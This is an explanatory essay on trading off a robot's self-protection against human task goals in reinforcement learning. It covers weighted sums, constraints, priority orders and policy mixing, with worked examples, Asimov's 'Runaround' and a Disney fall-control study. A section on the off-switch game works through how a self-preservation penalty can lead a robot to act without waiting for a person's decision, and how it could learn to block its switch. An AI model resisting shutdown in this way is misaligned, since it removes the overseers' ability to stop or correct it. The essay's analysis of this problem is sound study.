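# Balancing a robot's own safety against human goals when training its policy

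## Two returns and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Roboticists use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and balance. Much of that training takes place in simulation, because an untrained robot falls often and repeated falls would break a real one.

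People want a robot to do a task, such as moving boxes or crossing a room, but the robot can break its own body while doing it. An engineer can add both concerns into one score, or keep two scores and state a rule for combining them. The choice of rule matters because three common rules, applied to the same handful of candidate behaviours, can each rank a different behaviour highest.

### From one step to two returns

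The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the trunk, and an action is a set of motor commands, sent perhaps fifty times a second. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

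A policy, written π, maps what the robot senses to what it does. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random with set probabilities. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards the robot receives as it follows the policy, with the first reward counted in full, the second multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. Floors, pushes and sensor noise differ from run to run, so training maximizes the expected return, which is the average over all such runs.

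Now let one stream, r_H, reward what people want, and let another, c, charge the robot whenever it endangers itself. Each policy then has a human return and a robot-safety cost:

J_H(π) = E[ r_H(0) + γ r_H(1) + γ² r_H(2) + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … ]

Here E stands for the expectation and the number in brackets counts the steps. Training should make J_H large and keep J_C small.

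The discount makes later falls count for less in J_C. With γ = 0.99 and fifty actions a second, a fall one second ahead counts for about 60 per cent of its full value, and a fall ten seconds ahead for under 1 per cent. A robot that staggers for ten seconds and then crashes can therefore have a very low J_C. Roijers and colleagues note that the return for tasks with a definite end is typically an undiscounted sum. A late fall then counts as much as an early one.

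### What the robot-safety cost covers

"Robot-oriented" safety concerns damage to the robot itself from falls, hard impacts of a foot or the trunk, joints driven against their end stops, and torques too high for the motors or their gears. The robot's sensors detect most of these events, so a cost is easy to define. It might be 1 when the trunk touches the floor, or the number of newton-metres by which a motor exceeds its torque rating.

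Robotics papers often use "safety" more broadly, or to mean something else. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) lists harm to the environment, to humans and to the robot together. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), a six-joint arm must reach a goal position while a person works at the same table, and the guarantee concerns only that person. *ContactRL* (2025) covers robots whose tasks involve touching people and sets a force threshold of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. A policy that learned only to reach its target exceeded the threshold in 52 per cent of runs. Adding a reward term for low force cut that to 13 per cent, and further terms for smooth motion and a careful approach reduced it to 0.2 per cent.

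A gentle touch protects both the robot's wrist and the person's arm. But protecting the robot can conflict with protecting people, as when a falling humanoid could save itself by grabbing a bystander, or when an arm with overheating motors is holding a heavy load above someone's foot. A low J_C is therefore not evidence that people are safe, and harm to them needs to be included in r_H or given a separate limit.

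One proposal puts the robot's safety and human values into separate stages. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023), a perspective article without experiments, begins with safe exploration, in which a robot new to a place must protect itself and its surroundings, including other agents. In the second stage, safety value alignment, the robot learns what people intend and which behaviour they find acceptable. The last stage is safe collaboration on shared goals. The article's most useful observation is that a system can detect a broken arm or a collision automatically, but only people can supply the signal for whether a self-driving car should cut in line, and they may misstate it, by mistake or on purpose. The measure of human wishes is therefore less reliable than the measure of the robot's safety, and a policy can learn to score well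 on it while serving those wishes badly.

Even with the automatic signal, a robot without a model of its own dynamics cannot learn to avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Staging the training determines only the order in which the robot learns. After training, the robot still has one body and one policy, and every motor command affects both J_H and J_C.

### Four policies and an exchange rate

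Suppose a legged robot carries boxes up a ramp, and each episode is one shift. J_H is the expected number of boxes delivered. The cost is 1 if the robot damages itself, which ends the shift, and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, J_C is the chance of damage. The engineers can choose from four deterministic policies, ranging from a run (A) to a crawl (C). The last four columns of the table give each policy's expected number of boxes minus w times its chance of damage, for four values of w.

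| Policy | J_H | Chance of damage | w = 4 | w = 30 | w = 50 | w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 8.8 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −14.0 |
| B | 8 | 0.10 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.02 | 3.92 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| D | 5.5 | 0.055 | 5.28 | 3.85 | 2.75 | 1.1 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. No policy in the table dominates another, because each one that delivers more boxes also takes more damage. All four policies therefore lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no available policy dominates.

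The weighted sum turns the two objectives into one:

maximise J_H(π) − w J_C(π)

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls weighted sums by far the most popular way of merging objectives in such problems. They are popular largely because they are convenient. A weighted sum of two returns is the return of a weighted sum of rewards, so the engineer can give the robot a reward of r_H − w c at every step and run any standard algorithm. The weight w sets how much damage to the robot counts against the human's goals, so with w = 30, one damaged robot counts as much as thirty boxes.

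A and B tie when 10 − 0.30w = 8 − 0.10w, which gives w = 10. B and C tie when 8 − 0.10w = 4 − 0.02w, which gives w = 50. So A is best when w is below 10, B when it is between 10 and 50, and C when it is above 50. D is never best, because it beats C only when w is below about 43 and beats B only when w is above about 56.

No weight selects D because, when damage is plotted on the horizontal axis and boxes on the vertical one, D lies below the straight line from C to B. At D's damage rate of 0.055, that line is at 5.75 boxes. A weight sets the slope of a second line, and the policy it selects is the first point this line touches as it slides down the plot. Whatever the slope, the line touches C or B before D. Roijers and colleagues describe the same problem for a mining company, whose owner prefers a site with some of both minerals although at every set of prices one of the two specialised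 sites is worth more. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a numerical example with three Pareto-optimal policies, one of which no weight selects.

The effect can be even starker in a continuous problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. If the limit is replaced by a weighted sin x term added to the objective, every weight under 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight over 1 gives x = 0, which uses none of what the limit allows. No weight gives the right answer, which lies between these two points.

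Weights can select D if they are applied to shortfalls. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) favour a rule named after the mathematician Tchebycheff. Apart from a small technical constant, the rule measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best values here are 10 boxes and a damage rate of 0.02. With a weight of 100 on damage and 1 on boxes, D's largest weighted shortfall is 4.5, against 6 for C, 8 for B and 28 for A. The rule therefore picks D, but it lacks the convenience of a weighted sum, which splits into a reward for each step.

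### Ranking the objectives, or setting a limit

A priority order makes one objective count absolutely and lets the other break ties. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the exact definition, which for a robot that puts its own safety first reads:

π′ ranks above π if J_C(π′) < J_C(π), or if J_C(π′) = J_C(π) and J_H(π′) > J_H(π)

When the robot's safety return has priority, the policies rank C, D, B, A. Giving the human return priority reverses the order. The weakness of a strict priority order is that expected values rarely tie exactly, so the lower objective rarely affects the ranking. With safety first, a fifth policy that leaves the robot parked in its charger, moving no boxes and taking no damage, would beat all four. Anyone who trains a robot on a priority order has to decide how close two values must be to count as tied.

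A constraint replaces the tie with a limit d:

maximise J_H(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

This is the constrained Markov decision process, which Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state in the same form for any number of costs. At d = 0.05 the best single policy is C. At 0.06 it is D, which no weight could select, and at 0.10 it is B. At 0.01 no policy meets the limit, so the problem has no solution, whereas a weighted sum always selects a policy. Roijers and colleagues point out that a constraint is a kind of ranking, since any policy that meets the limit beats any policy that does not, no matter how many boxes each delivers. A policy gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires, so at d = 0.10 B beats C, although C breaks a fifth as often.

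A reader of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, suggested that any fixed rule for combining objectives amounts to ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. This is true of the weighted sum. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single per-step reward ranks all policies as the priority order or the constraint does, apart from degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Their standard is demanding because the reward has to reproduce the entire ranking. Some reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy come out best, even D, but whoever wrote it would need to know already that D was the one to choose. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters in practice because training on a real robotics problem seldom finds the very best policy, so the ranking among the imperfect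 ones decides what the engineers get.

Ramirez and colleagues make the strongest practical case for limits, writing about deep learning in general. Choosing a weight fixes a trade-off but doesn't control the level that results. In one of their examples, a network had to shed half its parameters, and finding a weight that achieved this took seven complete training runs. For the box-carrying robot, a search for a damage rate of 0.05 would never succeed, because the rate is 0.10 at w = 49 and 0.02 at w = 51, and no weight gives 0.05. The 0.2 per cent in *ContactRL* also came from a search over weights, and the objective contains no target rate. Limits also help with accountability. Lowering w from 60 to 40 in a settings file makes the robot break five times as often but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the limit d from 0.02 to 0.10 has the same effect and makes the increase explicit.

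Ramirez and colleagues exempt soft preferences from their argument, which seems right. Smith and colleagues report that in a toy problem about breakable bottles, an agent with a cautious but flexible trade-off succeeded faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold, though one toy problem proves little. Still, a penalty weighed against the task reward is the natural tool for damage such as scuffed covers, while a limit is easier to defend when damage means a cracked hip joint and a month out of service.

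### Mixing two policies

At d = 0.05, policy C uses less than half of the damage that the limit permits. A weighted coin does better. Let the robot draw B at the start of a shift with probability 0.375 and C otherwise:

damage: 0.375 × 0.10 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.05

boxes: 0.375 × 8 + 0.625 × 4 = 5.5

The mix meets the limit on average and delivers as many boxes as D with slightly less damage, so D is on the Pareto front only if mixing is not allowed. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the combinations of returns that stochastic policies can attain form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every policy on the front is then optimal for some choice of positive weights. This makes the cosine example a much weaker objection in reinforcement learning, though the objections about tuning and accountability still apply.

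The robot can also randomise during a shift, rather than flipping a coin at the start. For finite problems that score policies by long-run average cost, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy can reach any point between two neighbouring corners by randomising in at most one state. On the ramp, for example, the robot could choose its gait at random at a single spot.

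This mixture meets the limit only on average, though. In a thousand shifts, B would run 375 and break the robot about 37 times, while C would run 625 and break it about 12 times. During a B shift, the chance of a break is twice the limit. Roijers and colleagues think a coin flip may be inappropriate for choosing a patient's treatment, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) raises similar doubts about accountability in engineering. But ruling out chance makes the problem harder to solve. The same essay proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large problem. With random policies and a single discount factor, the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

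The essay also shows that a constrained Markov decision process, unlike an ordinary one, may have no single policy that is best from every starting state. In its two-state example, the agent can stay in the left state, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. In the right state it earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the constrained reward must average at least zero. If three episodes in four start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. If all of them start on the left, it must always stay, and if half do, it can always move. Similarly, a robot that meets its limit over the starting poses used in training can exceed it in a workplace where more shifts begin from bad poses.

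Raising the limit d from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the robot use B more often and gains half a box, a rate of 50 boxes per unit of damage probability. This rate is also the weight at which B and C tie. Fixing w = 50 is not enough to enforce the limit, because B, C and every mixture of them then score the same. An ordinary algorithm may return B, which exceeds the limit, or C, which gains fewer boxes than the limit allows. Constrained training therefore usually keeps adjusting the weight, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below the limit.

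The two objectives can also conflict within a single training update. A neural-network policy learns in small steps along a gradient, the direction of parameter change that improves a score fastest, and the direction that delivers more boxes may well be one that breaks more robots. Gu and colleagues observe that methods that alternate between improving reward and reducing cost can undo in one step what they gained in the previous one. When the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their method removes from each the part that opposes the other before adding them; otherwise it adds them unchanged. In their simulated tests, it balanced reward and safety better than several earlier algorithms. The method makes learning steadier, but someone still has to choose d.

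## Asimov's "Runaround": ranking obedience and self-protection

In *Runaround* (1942), by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, a robot gets stuck between obeying an order and protecting itself. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to reopen a mine on the sunlit side of Mercury. The photocell banks that shield their station from the heat are failing, and they need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy, their only modern robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not returned. Donovan has tracked its radio signal for two of those hours, and his map shows that it has circled the pool four times.

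The Three Laws of Robotics govern every robot in the story. A robot must not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the first two laws. As written, the laws put human safety first, then obedience, then self-protection.

Powell works out that each rule in Speedy's brain sets up a "potential", a push of a certain strength, and the stronger push wins. Normally an order produces a stronger push than danger does. But Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its makers strengthened its self-protection. Donovan also weakened the order's push by wording it as a routine errand. Carbon monoxide seeps out of the ground near the pool and corrodes iron, Speedy's main material. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, until self-protection pushes it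 back as strongly as the order pushes it forward.

### A toy model of the stall

Asimov gives no equations, but a toy model illustrates the mechanism. Let r be the robot's distance from the pool. The order pulls the robot inwards with constant strength k, and the danger pushes it outwards with strength a/r², where a is larger for a robot with stronger self-protection. The two balance when

k = a/r², which gives r = √(a/k)

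The push is stronger than the pull inside that distance and weaker outside it, so the robot returns to the same ring after any disturbance. With k = 1 and a = 4, the ring is 2 miles out. Quadrupling self-protection to a = 16 doubles that distance to 4 miles, while making the order four times as urgent instead halves the original distance to 1 mile.

This is why the engineers' first rescue attempt fails. They have two old robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, so that the extra danger will drive Speedy away from the pool. Speedy retreats but goes back to circling once the gas drifts off. In the model, the gas temporarily raises a from 4 to 9, which moves the ring from 2 miles to 3.

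A robot trained by reinforcement learning can end up on the same ring. Suppose an engineer penalizes it at every step by kr, where r is its distance from the goal, which is a common way to speed up learning, and by a/r for danger. The total penalty, kr + a/r, is smallest at r = √(a/k), so a perfectly trained robot would walk to the ring and stop there. A large one-off reward for collecting the selenium could make it continue to the pool, provided that the danger penalty there is finite.

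Circling brings back no selenium, and the corrosion continues, so Speedy is limping by the time the engineers arrive with the acid. A robot that never left the station would also bring back nothing, but it would be undamaged. Over a whole trip, staying at the station therefore dominates circling, so no positive weights on J_H and J_C would select circling, and neither would a priority order in either direction. Speedy's brain makes the mistake of comparing pushes at each moment instead of the results of whole trips. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, retell the story as a tension between safety and performance. That tension exists for any robot, but one that compared whole trips would either stay at the station or accept some damage to get the selenium.

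### What a strict ranking would have done

Under the Laws as written, even a casual order outranks self-protection, so Speedy would have walked into the gas and might have collapsed there. The engineers had no other robot fast enough for the job, so they could have died if it had obeyed. The best action was to report the danger and ask to try another of the three selenium pools the engineers knew about. At the end of the story they send Speedy to a different pool, with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

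Donovan's order also left out the most important fact, that he and Powell would die without the selenium. He told Speedy only that they needed some. Had Speedy known, the rule against letting people come to harm would have applied from the start. That rule finally ends the stall when Powell walks so far into the sunlight that he cannot get back alone, and calls for help. Speedy's brain weighs obedience and self-protection against each other, but human safety takes priority over both, so he carries Powell to the shade.

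A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart. For the four box-carrying policies, any w above 56 gives the same order as a strict safety-first ranking, and any w below 10 gives the human-first order. The imitation can fail when two policies do almost equal damage. A fifth policy might damage the robot in 1.99 per cent of shifts, against 2 per cent for C, but deliver one box instead of four. The strict safety-first ranking places it above C, but the weighted sum does so only if w exceeds 30,000. Since the difference in damage can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight works for every case. Speedy's makers also relied on weights to imitate a ranking, but his stronger self-protection and a casually given order together meant that the weights were no longer far enough apart.

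### Learning a priority order

Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the Laws as impossible to program because they are written in English. A language model can now check an instruction against written rules. The team tested this on its own benchmark of desirable and undesirable instructions. The best result with machine-written rules agreed with human judgement 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with hand-written rules or no rules. However, a robot that learns by trial and error needs its ranking expressed as numbers.

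Work on ranked objectives in sequential decisions goes back at least to the 1970s, according to *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) studied such problems for learning agents and considered them most useful when a further criterion can be used to choose among several optimal solutions. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present a family of algorithms that learn under a priority order of two or more rewards. They prove that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal under that order, and also use them to impose safety constraints.

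A robot can implement a ranking by storing two estimates for each action in each state: Q_H for the future human return and Q_C for the future robot-safety cost. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates each estimate after every step by moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With safety ranked first, the robot considers only the actions with the lowest Q_C and takes the one with the highest Q_H. The updates to Q_H must use the same filter, because otherwise they count boxes from later actions that the ranking rules out.

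Here is an invented choice for the box-carrying robot at the foot of its ramp:

| Action | Chance of damage from here on (Q_C) | Boxes from here on (Q_H) |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 0.0018 | 4 |
| Stride | 0.0030 | 7 |

A strict ranking with safety first selects standing still, and gives up four boxes to avoid less than one extra breakage in a thousand shifts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives ranked objectives from axioms, shows that any gain on the higher objective, however small, outweighs any gain on the lower one. The number of boxes therefore almost never matters, because exact ties in safety are rare. Learning makes this worse. If the estimates of Q_C are off by 0.001 either way, which is more than the gap between standing and shuffling, random error can decide which action looks safest, and the robot still ignores the boxes.

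Strict ranking works better where options often tie exactly on the top priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives an example with two starting states. From the first, the agent must give up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From the second, both directions are equally safe, so it takes the one with more reward. Strict ranking also suits tasks where reaching a goal ranks above saving time, since many routes reach the goal with certainty.

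For continuous values, the usual fix is a threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the user sets a threshold for every objective except the last, and the method clips values there so that any further improvement counts as a tie. With a damage threshold of 0.002, standing and shuffling tie, so the robot shuffles. At 0.005, all three actions tie, so it strides. At 0.0005, no action meets the threshold, so the robot stands still because that comes closest to meeting it. A plain constraint gives no answer here. Among the four policies for a whole shift, a thresholded ranking would have selected C even at the unattainable limit of 0.01.

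According to the same paper, thresholded ranking has not become common because it needs a specialised learning algorithm. A simple algorithm can exceed the threshold by ignoring risk the robot has already taken. Suppose the threshold for a whole shift is 0.05 and the morning carries an unavoidable damage risk of 0.02. If the robot applies the 0.05 threshold afresh at noon, it can plan an afternoon with a risk of 0.05, which brings the risk for the shift to about 0.069. To keep the whole shift at 0.05, the threshold at noon must be about 0.031.

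Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, doubt that fixed thresholds are the right tool. Nobody may know the right threshold in advance, and it seems odd for an objective to have full priority just below the line and none just above it. They also warn that an agent with dozens of strictly ranked objectives would mostly do nothing, because almost any action harms at least one of them. Their preferred alternative transforms the value on each objective and then adds up the results:

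f(x) = ln(x + 1) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for losses, where x is negative

Under this rule, a gain of 0.11 on one objective makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another. A loss of 1 needs a gain of about 4.6, and a loss of 3 needs a gain of about 190 million. Small losses therefore trade almost one for one, while large ones are close to forbidden. But which losses count as large depends on the units. If an engineer counts damage in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars, a much smaller gain can make up for a loss that was close to forbidden. Choosing a scale therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing a threshold.

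### Recharging or playing

Robots in people's homes face a mild version of Speedy's problem when the battery runs low. *Robot self-preservation and adaptation to user preferences in game play* (Castro-González, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot with two levels of Q-learning, one for managing energy, or "how to survive", and one for adapting its behaviour to its user's preferences. The robot learned to manage its energy in simulation and learned the preferences from real people. *Two-Level Reinforcement Learning Framework for Self-Sustained Personal Robots* (Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues), a follow-up that shares an author, reports that the original robot, an early version of the robot dog Aibo, ran for extended periods without emptying its battery and learned an effective way to engage its users.

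Fujii and colleagues repeated the work with a newer robot, the Miro-E. In simulation, the robot chose between playing and going to its dock, and its battery level ranged from 6 (full) to 0. The reward was 100 for choosing to play and -100 for choosing to dock. If the battery ran flat, the penalty was 100 times the number of steps since the last charge. Over 200 training episodes, the robot learned to value playing above docking until the battery fell to somewhere between levels 2 and 1, and to value docking more after that. On the real robot, a pat on the head gave a reward of 10. Over an hour-long test, the robot changed how often it tracked a ball, responded to sounds or looked for a face.

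The energy level uses a weighted sum, although the design looks like a priority order with survival on top. Playing represents what people want, and the sizes of the rewards and penalties determine when the robot leaves for its dock. The team tested the two levels separately, so we cannot tell from their results what the robot does when a child is patting its head and the battery is at level 1.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe both strict and flexible ways of settling such conflicts. They distinguish needs, which a designer builds in (such as a charged battery), from missions, which the robot learns from its user. In a hard hierarchy, the robot must fully satisfy some needs or missions before others affect its behaviour. Their example is a robot that must not hurt people or damage objects while cleaning a house. A softer scheme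 lets needs and missions trade off against each other.

Sixteen imagined trials illustrate the framework. Docking has a utility of 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3 of its capacity, and none when it is full. Visiting a person by day earns 1 for the person's smile, and 1 more once the user makes daytime visits a mission. Night visits at first carry no reward or penalty, so the robot has no reason to leave a sleeping person alone. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. In the last trial the robot both visits and recharges at night, and scores −9 on its missions.

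To extend their scenario, suppose the robot's battery is almost empty one night and the only way to the charger leads past the sleeper. Going there scores −10 for the visit, 1 for recharging at night and about 1 for the energy, a total of −8. Staying put scores 0, so the robot lets its battery run flat. If the energy need were at the top of a hard hierarchy, the robot would disturb the sleeper every time. A user who sets the penalty to protect someone's sleep also decides, perhaps without noticing, that the robot should run flat rather than disturb them.

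### Which should come first

One reason to rank self-protection below human orders is that people can repair or replace a machine. They may also have good reasons to sacrifice it, which may depend on things it can't sense. But a robot is no use to people while it is broken, so in the box-carrying example the best policy depends on how long repairs take. If each breakdown takes the robot out of service for n shifts, a policy with damage rate p averages J_H/(1 + pn) boxes per shift in the long run. With one-shift repairs, the run (A) is still best. With five-shift repairs, B is best at 5.3 boxes per shift, against 4.0 for A. With twenty-shift repairs, the crawl (C) is best at 2.9, against 1.4 for A.

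A human return that covers months of work already includes a reason to protect the robot, so putting that return first need not make the robot reckless. But training rarely uses such a long horizon. Discounting makes next week's boxes count for almost nothing, which is one reason to penalize damage separately.

The people who give orders can also know less than the robot. Donovan didn't know there was gas at the pool. If self-protection only broke ties, anyone with authority to give orders could destroy an expensive machine through carelessness or spite.

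The more serious worry about self-protection is that a robot may resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this problem using what they called the off-switch game, in which a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to press the switch. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person presses the switch exactly when the plan is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot whose only goal is to do what the person wants will therefore wait and leave the switch alone, because the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good, which the robot does not know.

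Two changes weaken this result. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act at once when e is above 40 per cent. If the robot also subtracts s from its return when it is switched off, waiting for a person who makes no mistakes is worth 6 − 0.4s. When s is greater than 10, the robot acts without waiting, including in the 40 per cent of cases where the person would have stopped it. If the robot ranked the human return strictly above its own safety, s could only break ties, and the robot would wait however large s was.

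Whether self-protection makes a robot resist shutdown depends largely on what it protects. Asimov's rule covers the robot's existence, which a shutdown might seem to threaten. A penalty for falls and overloaded joints doesn't apply to the shutdown itself. But a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride will fall, so the penalty gives it some reason to avoid the off switch unless the shutdown routine first lowers it safely to the ground. Removing self-protection altogether would not solve the problem. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes delivers fewer whenever someone stops it, and if its training included a way to block the switch, it could learn to block it.

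Ranking obedience above self-protection does not guarantee that a robot will stop on command, either. While Powell is dying in the sunlight, one of the old robots comes to save him. He orders it to stop, but it keeps coming because the rule against letting people come to harm outranks obedience. It is therefore safer to build the stop command into hardware that the policy cannot override than to add it to the ranking. For ordinary orders, a damage threshold that a named person can raise in an emergency seems better than either strict ranking. It would have let Speedy turn back from the gas and report it, and the engineers could then have decided whether the selenium was worth risking the robot.

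## A biped that falls softly into a chosen pose: fixed weights

Even when a fall interrupts a robot's task, people may care how it lands. An animator may want a character robot to end up sprawled on its side, and an engineer may want it to land in a position it can stand up from. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research in Zurich trained a two-legged robot to end its fall in a pose the user picks while damaging itself as little as possible. They combined the two aims in a sum with fixed weights.

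The robot is 84 centimetres tall, weighs 16.2 kilograms and has 20 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the body's tilt and speed, the joint angles and speeds, and its own last two actions, and then sets a target angle for each joint. It also receives the desired end pose, given as a body orientation and an angle for every joint. A user can ask a robot that is stumbling backwards to finish on its front with its arms shielding its head. The human return J_H measures how closely the robot matches the desired pose, and the robot-safety cost J_C measures how violently it lands.

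### The reward, term by term

At every step the robot receives the sum of these terms, each multiplied by its weight:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force (penalty) | Squared force on each body part, scaled by the part's sensitivity | 200 |
| Root acceleration (penalty) | Squared acceleration of the body's base, or "root" | 0.2 |
| End pose (penalty) | Squared errors in body tilt and joint angles, times a ramp u(t) | 20 |
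| Joint torque (penalty) | Effort of the motors | 0.001 |
| Joint acceleration (penalty) | Abrupt joint movement | 0.00000075 |
| Action rate (penalty) | Change in the commands from one step to the next | 0.1 |
| Action acceleration (penalty) | Change in that rate of change | 0.05 |
| Offset (bonus) | A constant 1 | 50 |

The sensitivity is 1 for the pelvis and legs, 2 for the elbows, 3 for the shoulders and 4 for the head. This order is based on earlier experiments, which damaged the head most, followed by the shoulders and elbows. The force is multiplied by the sensitivity before it is squared, so the penalty for a given force on the head is 16 times as large as for the same force on the pelvis. The penalty is 9 times as large for a shoulder and 4 times as large for an elbow.

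Squaring also rewards the robot for spreading a blow. Suppose the floor pushes up with 1,000 newtons and the robot could divide this freely among its pelvis, one elbow, one shoulder and its head. The penalty is lowest when each part's share is inversely proportional to its squared sensitivity, which gives 702, 176, 78 and 44 newtons respectively. That penalty is 30 per cent lower than if the pelvis took the whole force. Spreading a blow over time also helps, because half the force for twice as long halves the total penalty. A real body can't divide forces so freely, but the example shows that the penalty strongly discourages contact with the head without ruling it out.

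The root term penalizes jolts even when no part of the robot is touching anything. The pose terms ignore compass direction, so the robot can face any direction as long as the correct side is up. The torque and action penalties discourage wasted effort and vibration. The constant offset keeps the reward positive from the start of training, which makes learning easier. In episodes of equal length, it adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it does not affect which policy ranks highest.

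### Bringing in the pose late

A robot that chased its final pose from the first instant might hold its arms where the user wants them when they should be breaking the fall. Strauch and colleagues therefore multiply the pose terms by a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a blending time T_blend and then stays at 1:

u(t) = 3x² − 2x³, where x = t / T_blend

The value of u is 3/16 − 2/64 = 0.156 a quarter of the way through the blending time, 0.5 halfway through, and 0.844 at three quarters. The weight on the pose is therefore about 3, then 10, then 17, while the weight on contact force stays at 200. The curve is flat at both ends, so the reward never changes abruptly. The team chose T_blend by trial. They also let episodes run past the blending time, which helped the robot come to rest and hold its pose without jitter.

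Like *Robot Crash Course*, *Whole-body End-Effector Pose Tracking* (2024) schedules a reward over time, but its reward switches on abruptly instead of changing gradually. A four-legged robot with an arm gets four seconds to bring its gripper into position, and the tracking reward counts only during the last two, so the robot can take any route that its other reward terms allow.

Both schedules depend on elapsed time rather than on how far the robot has fallen. A robot shoved hard reaches the floor sooner than one that topples slowly, but u(t) rises at the same rate for both. The falling policy doesn't receive the time as an input, so it has to use the robot's motion to infer how far the fall has progressed. Only the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, receives the phase of the episode.

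### Training poses and training falls

A random choice of joint angles and body orientation often gives a pose that the robot could not rest in. The team therefore let simulated physics settle each pose. It drew random joint angles within the robot's limits, threw out those that made body parts collide, and gave the body a random orientation. It then dropped the simulated robot from four centimetres with its joints locked and recorded the pose in which it came to rest. Many robots landed on their backs and few on their sides, so the team kept generating poses and discarded those in orientations it already had enough of. This produced 24,000 poses for training and 2,000 for testing.

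Each training fall started with a tilt of up to 30 degrees in roll and pitch, and a speed of up to 2 metres a second along each axis. The simulation ran 4,096 robots in parallel for about 48 hours on one graphics card, which at fifty steps a second amounts to about 4.7 years of simulated falling.

Training on the large set of poses helped the policy reach poses it had not seen. On unseen test poses, a policy trained only on ten poses made by artists missed by an average of 1.03 radians (59 degrees) per joint, while the policy trained on the full set missed by 0.36 radians (21 degrees). On the artists' poses, which it had not seen either, the full-set policy missed by 0.30 radians, compared with 0.17 for the policy trained on them. Adding poses helped most when the training set was only a few per cent of its full size.

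### How soft the falls are

Engineers usually respond to a fall by cutting power to the joints, making them slack, or locking them. In simulation, Strauch and colleagues' policy substantially reduced both the maximum and the mean impact force compared with all three methods, with much less variation between falls. Locked joints made the robot topple like a single rigid object, while slack or unpowered joints let its parts interact in ways that were harder to predict.

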